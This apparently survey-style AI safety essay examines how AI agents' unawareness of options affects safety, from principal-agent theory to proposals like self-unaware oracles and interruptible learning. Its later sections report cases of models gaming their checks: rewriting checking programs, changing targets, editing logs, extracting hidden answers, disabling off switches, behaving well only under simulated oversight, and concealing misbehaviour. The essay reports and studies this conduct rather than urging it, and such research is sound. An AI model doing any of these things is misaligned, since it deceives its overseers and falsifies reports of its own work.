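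An agent who asks why the principal offered a contract will not always discover what she has hidden. Auster shows that the principal's optimal contract is justifiable under fairly mild conditions. The contract is incomplete, but it looks right to the agent because it makes the best use of every event he knows about.

Competition between principals is a greater threat to an agent's unawareness, because a rival can gain by informing him. If several owners want the same manager, one of them can hire him by pointing out that the others' contracts pay nothing after a recall. In Auster's model, owners keep revealing such gaps until he is fully aware. If he also rejects contracts that he finds unjustifiable, this result holds only when enough owners compete.

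### A principal who doesn't know all the options

In each of these models, the principal knows everything the agent could do. But employers often know less than the experts they hire, and the same is true of operators whose agent can write its own programs. *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2023) studies a principal who is unaware of some of her agent's possible actions. For example, a senior manager may rely on a procurement manager who knows products she has never heard of.

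The agent first tells the principal about as many additional options as he likes. She then decides which options to permit, and she can permit only those she is aware of. Afterwards he learns what the task requires and picks one of the permitted options. He always prefers a somewhat higher option than she does, such as a more expensive product, and she can't pay him to choose differently.

Suppose the task calls for some level θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent wants to choose θ, while the principal prefers θ − 0.1. If the principal knew every option, she would let the agent choose freely up to a cap of 0.8. But if she doesn't already know the options near 0.8, the agent does best to hide everything between about 0.72 and 0.88 and reveal the rest. She then permits everything up to 0.72, and also 0.88, which is as close to her preferred cap as any other option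 she knows. She would have refused 0.88 if she had known about the hidden options.

An agent in this position reveals extreme options and hides moderate ones. Auster and Pavoni report a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors that fits this pattern. Less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products and saw those products as more extreme. Because the data are self-reported, they support the theory only modestly.

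Listing permitted actions is equivalent to listing forbidden ones if the principal knows every option. If she doesn't, a list of forbidden actions leaves the agent free to do anything she hasn't thought of. He also has no reason to tell her about new options, since she might add them to the list.

For the scheduler, a rule against editing or deleting the log has two weaknesses. It doesn't cover setting a machine's clock back an hour so that late jobs appear to finish on time, and it draws the log to the attention of a scheduler that had never considered it. A list that permits only starting, delaying, moving and cancelling jobs excludes changes to the clock without anyone having to think of them. But the list can still fail, because "start a job" may include starting a program that edits the log. Auster and Pavoni rule this problem out by assuming that the principal fully understands every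 action she can name.

A list of permitted actions also excludes useful actions that the principal hasn't thought of. She can recover some of them by adding a clause that lets the agent propose additions once he knows what the task requires. She then decides on each request as it comes. Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which this clause always helps her if what she knows is held fixed. But the clause also encourages the agent to hold options back at the start and reveal them later, when it suits him. In the example, she gains from the clause only if she already knows an option within about 0.12 of her preferred cap.

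### Where the analogy with AI is weak

Von Thadden and Zhao assume that the principal knows the agent's default action and that this default does not change. An AI agent's default depends on its training and may vary between situations, and designers see it only in the situations they test. A bad default can hurt the principal as much as awareness does. In the illustration, an unaware agent who slacks off by default on the flat wage produces the same output as an aware one. At X = 2,000, the principal has to be 99.875 percent sure that the agent will work hard, so being sure that he is unaware is not enough.

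The models also assume that the principal knows a great deal about what the agent knows. Chen and Zhao describe their principal as "omniscient". Von Thadden and Zhao's principal may not know which agents are aware, but she knows what share of them are. An operator would have to estimate that share. To be 95 percent confident that it was below 0.125 percent, she would have to examine about 2,400 randomly chosen agents and find that none was aware. The examination would also have to detect awareness without creating it.

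In these models, an agent's awareness changes only when the principal reveals something or when an offer makes him think. But an AI agent may become aware of an action during its work, after the operators have decided how closely to watch it.

Operators also don't pay an AI agent a wage, so they don't have to compensate it for risk. Their costs of managing an aware agent come from permissions, monitoring and further training. If a safeguard makes an aware agent perform as well as an unaware one and costs k, silence is better for the operators only when q is below k/(0.4X). The illustration set k at 1. If the operators can make the log read-only for the scheduler at a cost of 0.01, the threshold at X = 20 falls from 12.5 percent to 0.125 percent. Silence is then worth considering only where every effective safeguard is expensive, or where the operators haven't thought of the action themselves.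 In the second case they aren't choosing to stay silent, and they can't know whether the agent is unaware too.

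## Which AI safety proposals depend on an agent leaving something out of its picture?

An operator who doesn't mention the log relies on a gap already in the scheduler's picture. Several AI safety proposals would create such a gap on purpose, leaving out the system itself, human minds, the agent's goal, or the chance that someone will interrupt the agent. Some of these proposals keep a fact from the agent. Others let the agent have the fact but give it an objective that doesn't depend on it, so telling the agent does no harm.

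### A predictor with no idea of itself

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If it understood that its answers affect people, it might choose answers for their effects, for example to persuade its operators to buy it more computers. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2019, proposes an oracle that doesn't know it exists. It would learn to fill in missing pieces of internet data, much as language models do, but its model of the world would contain nothing marked as "me".

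Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from the news that someone is running an AI project on that computer, but it never concludes that it is that project. To get a cure for cancer, the operators ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The oracle describes the scenario, and the operators test the treatment themselves.

This is unawareness by missing concept, because the oracle would have no concept of itself. Its designers would keep facts such as "I wrote 0 into this register" out of its world model. The oracle then couldn't choose an answer for its effect on what people do. The essay concludes that manipulation, deception and self-preservation are impossible for it.

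One commenter objects that evolution has no concept of itself either, yet it has produced behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Another applies the point to oracles. Suppose many groups run oracles, and some happen to give answers that encourage people to keep them running. Operators shut down the others, so eventually most surviving oracles have this bias, though none planned it.

The essay's author replies that an action with good results can become common in two ways. Bacteria find such actions by chance and then repeat them, while people can also plan them in advance. An oracle without self-knowledge could find them only by chance, and the author thinks only planning is unusually dangerous, because an action like seizing a power grid doesn't happen by accident. This is a fair answer to the worry that the oracle could find a dangerous action in a single lucky step. But evolution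 produced eyes and brains by accumulating small improvements, so the oracle's safety also depends on how many rounds of selection it goes through.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that nobody knows how to build such an oracle. A system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Once newspapers report the cancer cure, the oracle has to model "the oracle in Mexico" to predict the next cure. The author suggests asking for a scenario in which the inventors have no access to AI. This keeps the oracle out of the answer, but its data still includes the news stories. The commenter agrees that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, and the author concedes that the essay's definitions need work.

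The idea doesn't extend to the scheduler. The essay acknowledges that an agent soon has enough evidence to model itself if it issues commands and sees their results.

### Leaving out one part of the world

An AI system could instead lack a full model of just one subject. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. This is unawareness by omission, and possibly also by missing concept.

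It is difficult to leave one thing out of an AI's picture because most facts are linked to many others. Suppose an AI has to predict everything except what is in your basement. It still has to predict your electricity bill, the noises that come through the floor and what you carry up the stairs, all of which depend on the basement. Yudkowsky expects simple attempts at exclusion to lead the AI to build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role.

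His other example is a very good mathematician that never learns whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so casting out nines shows that it is divisible by 9. It also equals 3 × 111. Either calculation shows that it isn't prime. To keep the mathematician from finding out, the designer would have to block ordinary arithmetic whenever it led to 333.

The scheduler would have the same problem if its designer ruled out any model of the log but still wanted it to predict the midnight score. Because the score comes from the log, a scheduler that predicts the score well would probably learn some internal quantity that tracks the log's contents. If it also learned which commands change that quantity, it could plan to change the log.

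Yudkowsky notes that a partial exclusion may be enough in practice. The designer rarely needs an agent that is totally ignorant of one subject and predicts everything else perfectly. The scheduler can assign jobs well without predicting its score, which removes its main reason to model the log.

Arbital, a wiki that covered AI safety, applied this idea to minds in its article *Behaviorist genie*. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie would understand materials and machines in detail, but could model minds only in ways that its designers had approved. This limit should make it worse at manipulating its programmers, and should keep it from simulating people in so much detail that the simulations could suffer and from reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.

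The more facts are linked to a subject, the more excluding it would harm the genie's other predictions. Leaving out alien civilisations would hardly affect them, because nobody has seen any aliens, but people affect almost everything a useful AI deals with. To exclude people, the genie would need a reliable way to detect when it was modelling a person, even while modelling something that people partly influence. Human monitors could approve each new subject instead, but they would have to make 86,400 decisions a day if the genie opened one every second.

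Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in a comment on Arbital that people are very unlikely to give up so much capability for safety. He also doubts that the restriction makes control much easier. If an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, he argues, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This objection is partly addressed in the proposal, according to which a behaviorist genie would still need solutions to most of the other problems of control. Christiano's argument is therefore strong against relying on the exclusion alone. It is weaker against adding a partial exclusion as a second safeguard when that sacrifices little capability, though a ban on modelling people would sacrifice more.

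### Leaving out people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for more research on AI that doesn't model people at all. Their main concern is how people check an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the plan before building it. If the AI knows what they approve of, the plan may look good because it matches their preferences rather than because it would work.

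Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the plans an AI might propose is good, and that inspectors approve 90 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones. Half of the approved plans are then good. If the AI uses its knowledge of the inspectors to get 80 percent of its bad plans approved, only about 11 percent of the approved plans are good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

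Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of an AI's objective, the AI would minimise what it should maximise. An AI whose objective is about puzzles would then be bad at puzzles, but one with an accurate model of human preferences might pursue what people least want. A model of human psychology would also help a faulty system find the mistakes that people tend to make.

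The proposal relies on the agent being unaware of something because it lacks the concept. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. If a system learns from human text, its designers would have to filter the data or remove its knowledge of people later.

The most serious objection is that such an AI may not be very useful. Transit systems are for people, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Training on human feedback also teaches a system about the people who give it, especially if they judge its reasoning as well as its results, so avoiding human models could mean giving up a useful form of oversight. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that the approach has received too little practical research,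 without claiming that it is certain to work. Theorem proving and some kinds of engineering look like the best candidates, though people would still have to work out how to use the results to improve the future.

An AI with no concept of people can still end up fooling them. If designers rework the AI each time inspectors reject a flawed plan, they may eventually produce a version whose flaws the inspectors can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and expect it to be weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models its inspectors. Oracles that happen to keep themselves running can be selected in the same way.

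A scheduler whose picture left out people could not plan to hide a log edit from the operators, but it could still plan the edit itself, because that requires knowing only about a file and a score.

### Learning as if nobody interrupts

A robot that earns reward for finishing a task may learn to disable its stop button. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) looks for learning methods that avoid this. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, presents the work as a new approach to making AI accept correction. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises the aim as having the agent learn how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

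Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, already has this property. The agent keeps an estimate Q(S, A) of the total reward it can expect after taking action A in state S. After each step, it updates the estimate:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + (1/N) × [R + γ × maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)].

Here A is the action taken in state S, even if a supervisor chose it. N is the number of times A has been taken in S, R is the reward that followed, and S′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term maxₐ Q(S′, a) is the estimate for the best action in S′, and the agent uses it even if a supervisor is about to make it do something else.

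Suppose a robot can go straight to a workbench or first disable its stop button, which gives a reward of −1. At the workbench, the robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing the job and 0 for stopping. If the button works, a supervisor makes the robot stop half the time. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

1. At the workbench, finishing has an estimate of 10 and stopping has an estimate of 0, whether or not the button works. Interruptions add to the record for "stop" and leave the estimate for "finish" alone.
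2. Going straight there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the update uses the better of the two estimates.
3. Disabling the button first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

The robot leaves the button alone because disabling it carries a penalty of 1 and, by this calculation, brings no benefit. Sarsa, another common method, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the next action that actually takes place. Under Sarsa, going straight to the workbench is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5 and disabling the button is still worth 8, so the robot disables it.

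Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning learns the same values as it would without interference, however a supervisor changes the agent's actions, provided the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often. The guarantee would therefore not hold if a supervisor always prevented the robot from finishing.

The designers also have to record the right action. If they record "finish" when the supervisor has made the robot stop, the estimate for finishing falls to 5. Going straight to the workbench is then worth 4.5, and a Q-learning robot disables the button too.

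Langlois and Everitt tested several learning methods in small simulated worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch before heading for its goal. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions after that were random. In a third, it chose whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and whether to complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and aborted the task if the agent exploited the flaw in that simulation.

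| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under simulated oversight | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task and exploits in both settings | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using the action that took place | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, behaves well in simulation and exploits in reality | 2.7 |

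The averages follow from the rewards in the experiment. The agent receives 0 or 1 in simulation, 2 or 3 in reality, and −3 for an aborted task, and 10 percent of the time it ends up in the setting it didn't choose. An agent that always chose the real task and completed it honestly would average 1.8.

A Q-learning agent takes no account of changes to its actions, so it doesn't avoid the off switch's effects, but the whisky example shows that it doesn't avoid damage to itself either. Its failures under oversight can still be useful, because the supervisor keeps catching them and learns that the reward is flawed.

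Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and favour those that earn more reward. The method has no model of a supervisor, yet it found a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is simulating it. This result is a small experimental example of the objection about evolution and the oracle. Q-learning avoids the problem because of what its update rule calculates, not because its agent knows less.

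### Having a fact that makes no difference

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask the same question about changes to an agent's reward function, the program that scores it. An ordinary agent may gain by changing that program to give higher scores. One remedy is to have the agent judge every future state by the program it has now. If Θₖ is the current version and Θₜ a later one, the agent at time k maximises

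Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over future times t.

The agent then gains nothing directly by replacing the program with a more generous one. It may still want to protect the current program, because a new one would lead it to act differently later. That reason also disappears if the agent plans as if it will keep following the current program. It may know that an update is due at noon and still have nothing to gain by preventing it.

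Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is meant to collect diamonds, but whose reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function and considers future changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
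| Uses the current function and plans as if it won't change | Doesn't avoid the user, who corrects the function, and collects diamonds |

The result for the last agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on later versions of the function. If other programs could read the function and use it to decide whether to cooperate, the agent might have a reason to change it. An agent of this kind also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

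Using the current scoring program wouldn't stop the scheduler from editing its log, because the log is the program's input and an altered log would still score 100. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. One of their solutions, taken from Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. If the scoring program reads the scheduler's beliefs about which jobs finished on time, editing the log leaves the score at 80, because the scheduler still believes that a fifth of the jobs were late. This works only if the designers can interpret those beliefs correctly and the scheduler has no reason to distort them.

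If an operator mentions that the log is editable, a scheduler that was simply unaware of this gains an option worth 100. For a scheduler scored on its beliefs, editing the log is worth no more than honest work, so even if it knows everything about the log, it has no reason to raise its score by editing it. Its safety therefore doesn't require ignorance, but it does require the designers to get the objective right and the agent to keep it.

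### Hiding the agent's purpose

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, combines a hidden fact with an objective that discourages the agent from finding it out. Part of the agent's utility function, u′, sits in a sealed program. The agent can submit a possible state to that program and get a score, but can't read or change the program. It forgets the score once it has chosen an action, and it can't delete anything else from its memory. Its full utility is

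u(s, K) = u′(s) − k,

where K is what the agent knows and k is a penalty that grows with its knowledge of u′.

Garcia argues that people will correct an agent that misbehaves, and that the corrections will reveal something about its hidden goal. Since this knowledge permanently lowers its utility, the agent tries to behave in ways that nobody would want to correct, which requires working out what its designers want. Garcia claims that this holds whatever the hidden goal is, and that the approach works better as agents become more intelligent. The proposal is meant to prevent reward hacking, reward tampering and the pursuit of power as a means to other goals.

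In the terms used here, this agent is ignorant but not unaware, because it knows that it has a hidden goal and could make guesses about it. It may also have considered deceiving its operators, since nothing in the design stops it from considering that plan. It avoids deceiving them only if the penalty makes deception not worth the risk.

Suppose successful deception would be worth 100 and honest behaviour 80, while failed deception would be worth 0 minus the penalty k. If P is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, it deceives when

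100P − (1 − P)k > 80.

| Chance of success | Penalty needed to make honesty at least as good |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,900 |
| 99.9% | 19,900 |

Garcia replies that for any chance below 100 percent, some penalty is large enough. This is true, but designers have to set the penalty before they know how confident the agent will become. A more capable agent may have good reason to be more confident, so greater intelligence can weaken the protection while improving the agent's understanding of what people want. Garcia also acknowledges that the agent might change what its designers want instead of doing what they want now, and that it isn't clear how to implement the design in a language model.

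## Does trial and error lead an agent to actions it did not have in view?

A designer can leave an action out of the options an agent starts with, but an agent that learns by trial and error may still discover it, even if no other player reveals it. Such an agent acts, observes the reward that follows, and takes rewarded actions more often. Its chance of discovering the missing action depends on what it tries and how long it keeps trying.

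### Exploring for a missing action

A Markov decision process (S, A, P, R) has a set of states S and a set of actions A. P(s, s′, a) is the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and R(s, s′, a) is the reward for that step. For the scheduler, a state might be the list of waiting jobs and busy machines, and an action might be starting a job on machine 4.

*MDPs with Unawareness* gives the agent only some of the actions in A, plus a special action, "explore". Exploring doesn't change the state, but each try adds a new action to the agent's list with probability D(j, t), where j is the number of actions still missing and t − 1 is the number of tries that have already failed. D rises with t when someone feels for the on/off button of a new phone, because each failure brings them closer to finding it. D stays constant for random tests of a fixed set of possibilities,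 and it probably falls with t in a search for a proof.

The agent can learn near-optimal play if, for any probability below 1 and any margin above 0, it can bring its average reward within that margin of the best that the full set of actions allows, with at least that probability. Suppose the agent is missing one action, which is better than all the others, and no single try is certain to find it. D(t) is short for D(1, t). The agent can then learn near-optimal play if and only if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit.

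Knowing exactly how valuable the missing action is doesn't help the agent find it. A mathematician may know how valuable a proof that P ≠ NP would be and still not have one.

### How long can the action stay hidden?

The chance that the agent still hasn't found the action after T tries is the product of the chances of failing each time:

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(T)).

Two inequalities connect this product to the sum of the D(t).

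1. For any x ≥ 0, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). The product is therefore at most e^(−sum), where the sum runs from D(1) to D(T). If the sum grows without limit, the product falls to zero, so the agent is practically certain to find the action eventually.
2. If the sum is finite, the D(t) shrink towards zero, so they all lie below some number c < 1. For x between 0 and c, 1 − x is at least (1 − c)^(x/c). The product is therefore at least (1 − c)^(sum/c), which is above zero. The agent may never find the action, however long it tries.

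Take D(t) = 1/(t + 1). Try t then fails with probability t/(t + 1), and the product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which falls to zero. Now take D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². Try t fails with probability

1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1).

The first factors multiply to 1/(T + 1), as before, and the second factors multiply to (T + 2)/2. The product is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which approaches one half from above as T grows.

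| Tries | Still hidden if D(t) = 1/100 | Still hidden if D(t) = 1/(t + 1) | Still hidden if D(t) = 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

If the agent has a constant 1 in 100 chance of taking the action on each try, the action will probably not appear in ten tries but almost certainly will in a thousand, so a short test can be badly misleading.

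How fast the sum grows determines how long the agent needs. With D(t) = 1/(t + 1), 99 tries are enough to be 99 percent sure of finding the action. If the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the time needed can be exponential. The learning algorithm in *MDPs with Unawareness* explores each state until the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state, a constant 1 in 100 chance of finding the action on each try, and δ = 5 percent, it stops after 439 tries.

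The chance that the agent discovers the action is at most the sum of the D(t) over its whole period of use, so it stays below 1 percent if that sum is less than 0.01. A finite sum is not enough for a designer who wants the action to stay hidden, since D(t) = 1/(t + 1)² has a finite sum but still gives the agent an even chance of finding the action.

This theory is about an agent that suspects it is missing something and chooses to look. An agent that picks its moves partly at random can also find an action without looking for it. Whether it does depends on the set of moves it picks from. A scheduler that picks at random among keystrokes will eventually type the edit to the log. But if it picks among starting, delaying, moving and cancelling jobs, and none of these can run a program that writes files, then D(t) is zero at every try and it never edits the log.

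Advice can replace trial and error. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) pairs a learner that starts out unaware of factors critical to success with an expert who can tell it what it has missed. One piece of advice can save the learner thousands of tries. The operator's remark about the log could do the same for the scheduler.

### Trial and error in language models

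A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. Because the words are picked at random, every answer is a small exploration, even though the model doesn't choose to explore.

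*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model gives every finite text a probability above zero, unless the rules for generating text exclude it. That probability can be too small to matter in practice. A model that picked 20 words at random from a list of 100,000 would write a given 20-word command about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

Whether training finds an answer depends on how many answers it samples. In one set of experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 8 answers to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 answers per batch. Suppose, for illustration, that training runs for 500 of these batches and that the odds of sampling a certain answer stay the same until it first appears.

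| Chance per answer | Chance of appearing at least once in training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 40% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.005% |

After the answer has appeared and earned a higher reward than the others, training usually makes the model produce it more often, so training can reinforce it again. This doesn't always work. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model can learn from any example on which it earns a reward.

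A common training method, GRPO, learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem. If every answer fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) avoids this by first giving partial credit for each test that a program passes. When training switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems for about 450 steps, then suddenly found the key strategy.

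The scheduler's score gives partial credit from the first edit. On a day with 1,000 jobs, 200 of them late, deleting the line for one late job raises the score from 80 to about 80.08. The scheduler could find that small edit first by trial and error, then go on to delete more lines.

### Does training add solutions or make rare ones common?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement lets language models solve new problems or only makes them better at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

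1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the base model (the model before reinforcement) solves problem A 10 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. After training, the model solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. The average score on one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But if each model gets 256 attempts per problem and needs only one success, the base model scores about 96 percent and the trained model scores 50 percent.

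Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When they read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve, but that training on a stronger model's answers can go beyond that limit.

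The main counterexample is ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement for much longer. According to Wu and colleagues, its developers argue that training can add a lot where the base model was weak. Several of those developers then worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which compares ProRL models with their base model question by question, using up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but lost 175 that the base model had solved. Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model answered 96 percent of questions correctly with one attempt and the base model 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts.

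Later work supports each side. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, though losses increasingly offset these gains. With 256 failures on a problem, we can be 95 percent sure only that the base model's chance of success on each attempt is below about 1 in 85, so the paper's description of these as problems the base model "cannot reach at all" is too strong. On the other side, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which final answers a model gives but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

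In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined how models solve problems, which pass@k does not measure. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, using trees of new shapes, which suggests that they were reusing the smaller calculations in new combinations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can combine skills if the model already has each of them, and otherwise only amplifies what the model already does.

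That condition matches the difference between limited search and a missing concept. Reinforcement may combine parts of a plan that the scheduler already has, but it has much less to combine if the scheduler lacks a concept the plan needs.

### A rare action is not an absent one

If Yue and colleagues are right, a designer could learn what training might bring out by sampling the base model many times. But the sample could miss actions that are rare per attempt and still happen often in use. If the base model never edits the log in 8,192 attempts, the designer can be 95 percent sure only that the chance is below about 1 in 2,700 per attempt. A scheduler that runs 1,000 jobs a day with a chance just below that limit would edit the log about every three days, even without further training.

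If ProRL's developers are right, even a complete list of what the base model does wouldn't be enough for the designer, because it wouldn't cover the plans that training might put together from their parts.

An action that the agent's commands can't carry out stays unavailable until someone adds a command, but a rare action becomes common once training samples and rewards it. Rarity can therefore protect a fixed model for a short time but offers little protection during training that would reward the action.

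Training can also make a rare action rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training a model to favor its likeliest answers more strongly can leave it unable to solve problems it previously solved only by repeated sampling. If honest work earned the full reward throughout training, log edits might disappear in the same way. But the training would not have removed the idea of editing logs, and later training with a different reward could bring the edits back.

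This research mostly concerns correct answers that are rare because the problems are hard. Editing a log can take a single short command, so a capable model that rarely does it probably isn't held back by difficulty. The research may therefore underestimate how quickly training could make such edits common.

### How models come to cheat in training

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested how models find an easy way to cheat. They gave each model two files it could rewrite, one with a Countdown puzzle and one with the program that checks the solution. The model received the training reward if the check passed. A separate calculation, hidden from the model, recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

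Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60 percent of puzzles. It always did so by changing the target to a number it could reach, and it never altered the checking program.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions had passed the check, but about 1.2 percent, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Several then learned to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96 percent, nearly always by making the checking program approve everything. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, did not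 learn to cheat.

So a cheating rate near zero before reinforcement didn't show which models would later cheat. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Without examples, the 3-billion-parameter model found a way to make the puzzle easier, while the 7-billion-parameter model attacked the check after seeing examples.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied cheating in coding environments that the company uses to train its own models. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that learned to exploit these environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The models didn't have to discover the exploits by chance, because they had already learned about them from their instructions or from documents in their training data.

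Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. When the instructions described three exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. When only the documents described the exploits, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did in two runs each. All four models had picked up the information from the documents, but before reinforcement learning it had mostly not made them more likely to cheat. The researchers had to increase exploration during training before any model learned to use the exploits from documents alone.

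A GPT-OSS model in that experiment resembles the scheduler that knows its log is editable but never thinks of editing it. This gap lasted throughout training, even though training would have rewarded the model for cheating. But the gap was fragile, because every model learned to cheat when the researchers combined the documents with the description in the instructions.

Other models have found exploits that their developers left in place by accident. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models training on software tasks found copies of the code they were supposed to write, some in the project's version history, and used them to earn rewards. The developers hadn't told them where to look, but a model that already searches through a project's files can easily find such copies.

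### Cheating by a more capable model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

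METR tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

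METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The model cheated on every recorded attempt at several of the longer tasks, so leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for those tasks. This is possibly because a long task gives an agent more opportunities to come across an exploit. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Its evaluation doesn't show whether the model learned these methods during training or worked them out during the tasks. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get round restrictions and conceal misbehaviour.

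### Removing the reward for cheating

Good values may not keep an agent from using an exploit once it finds one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this with versions of gpt-oss-20b that had been through character training, which teaches a model to act on a set of rules or values. The study then trained them by reinforcement in coding environments that rewarded cheating. It measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution couldn't pass, and found that character training didn't prevent it. A scheduler that is honest at first may therefore not stay honest if its training rewards log edits.

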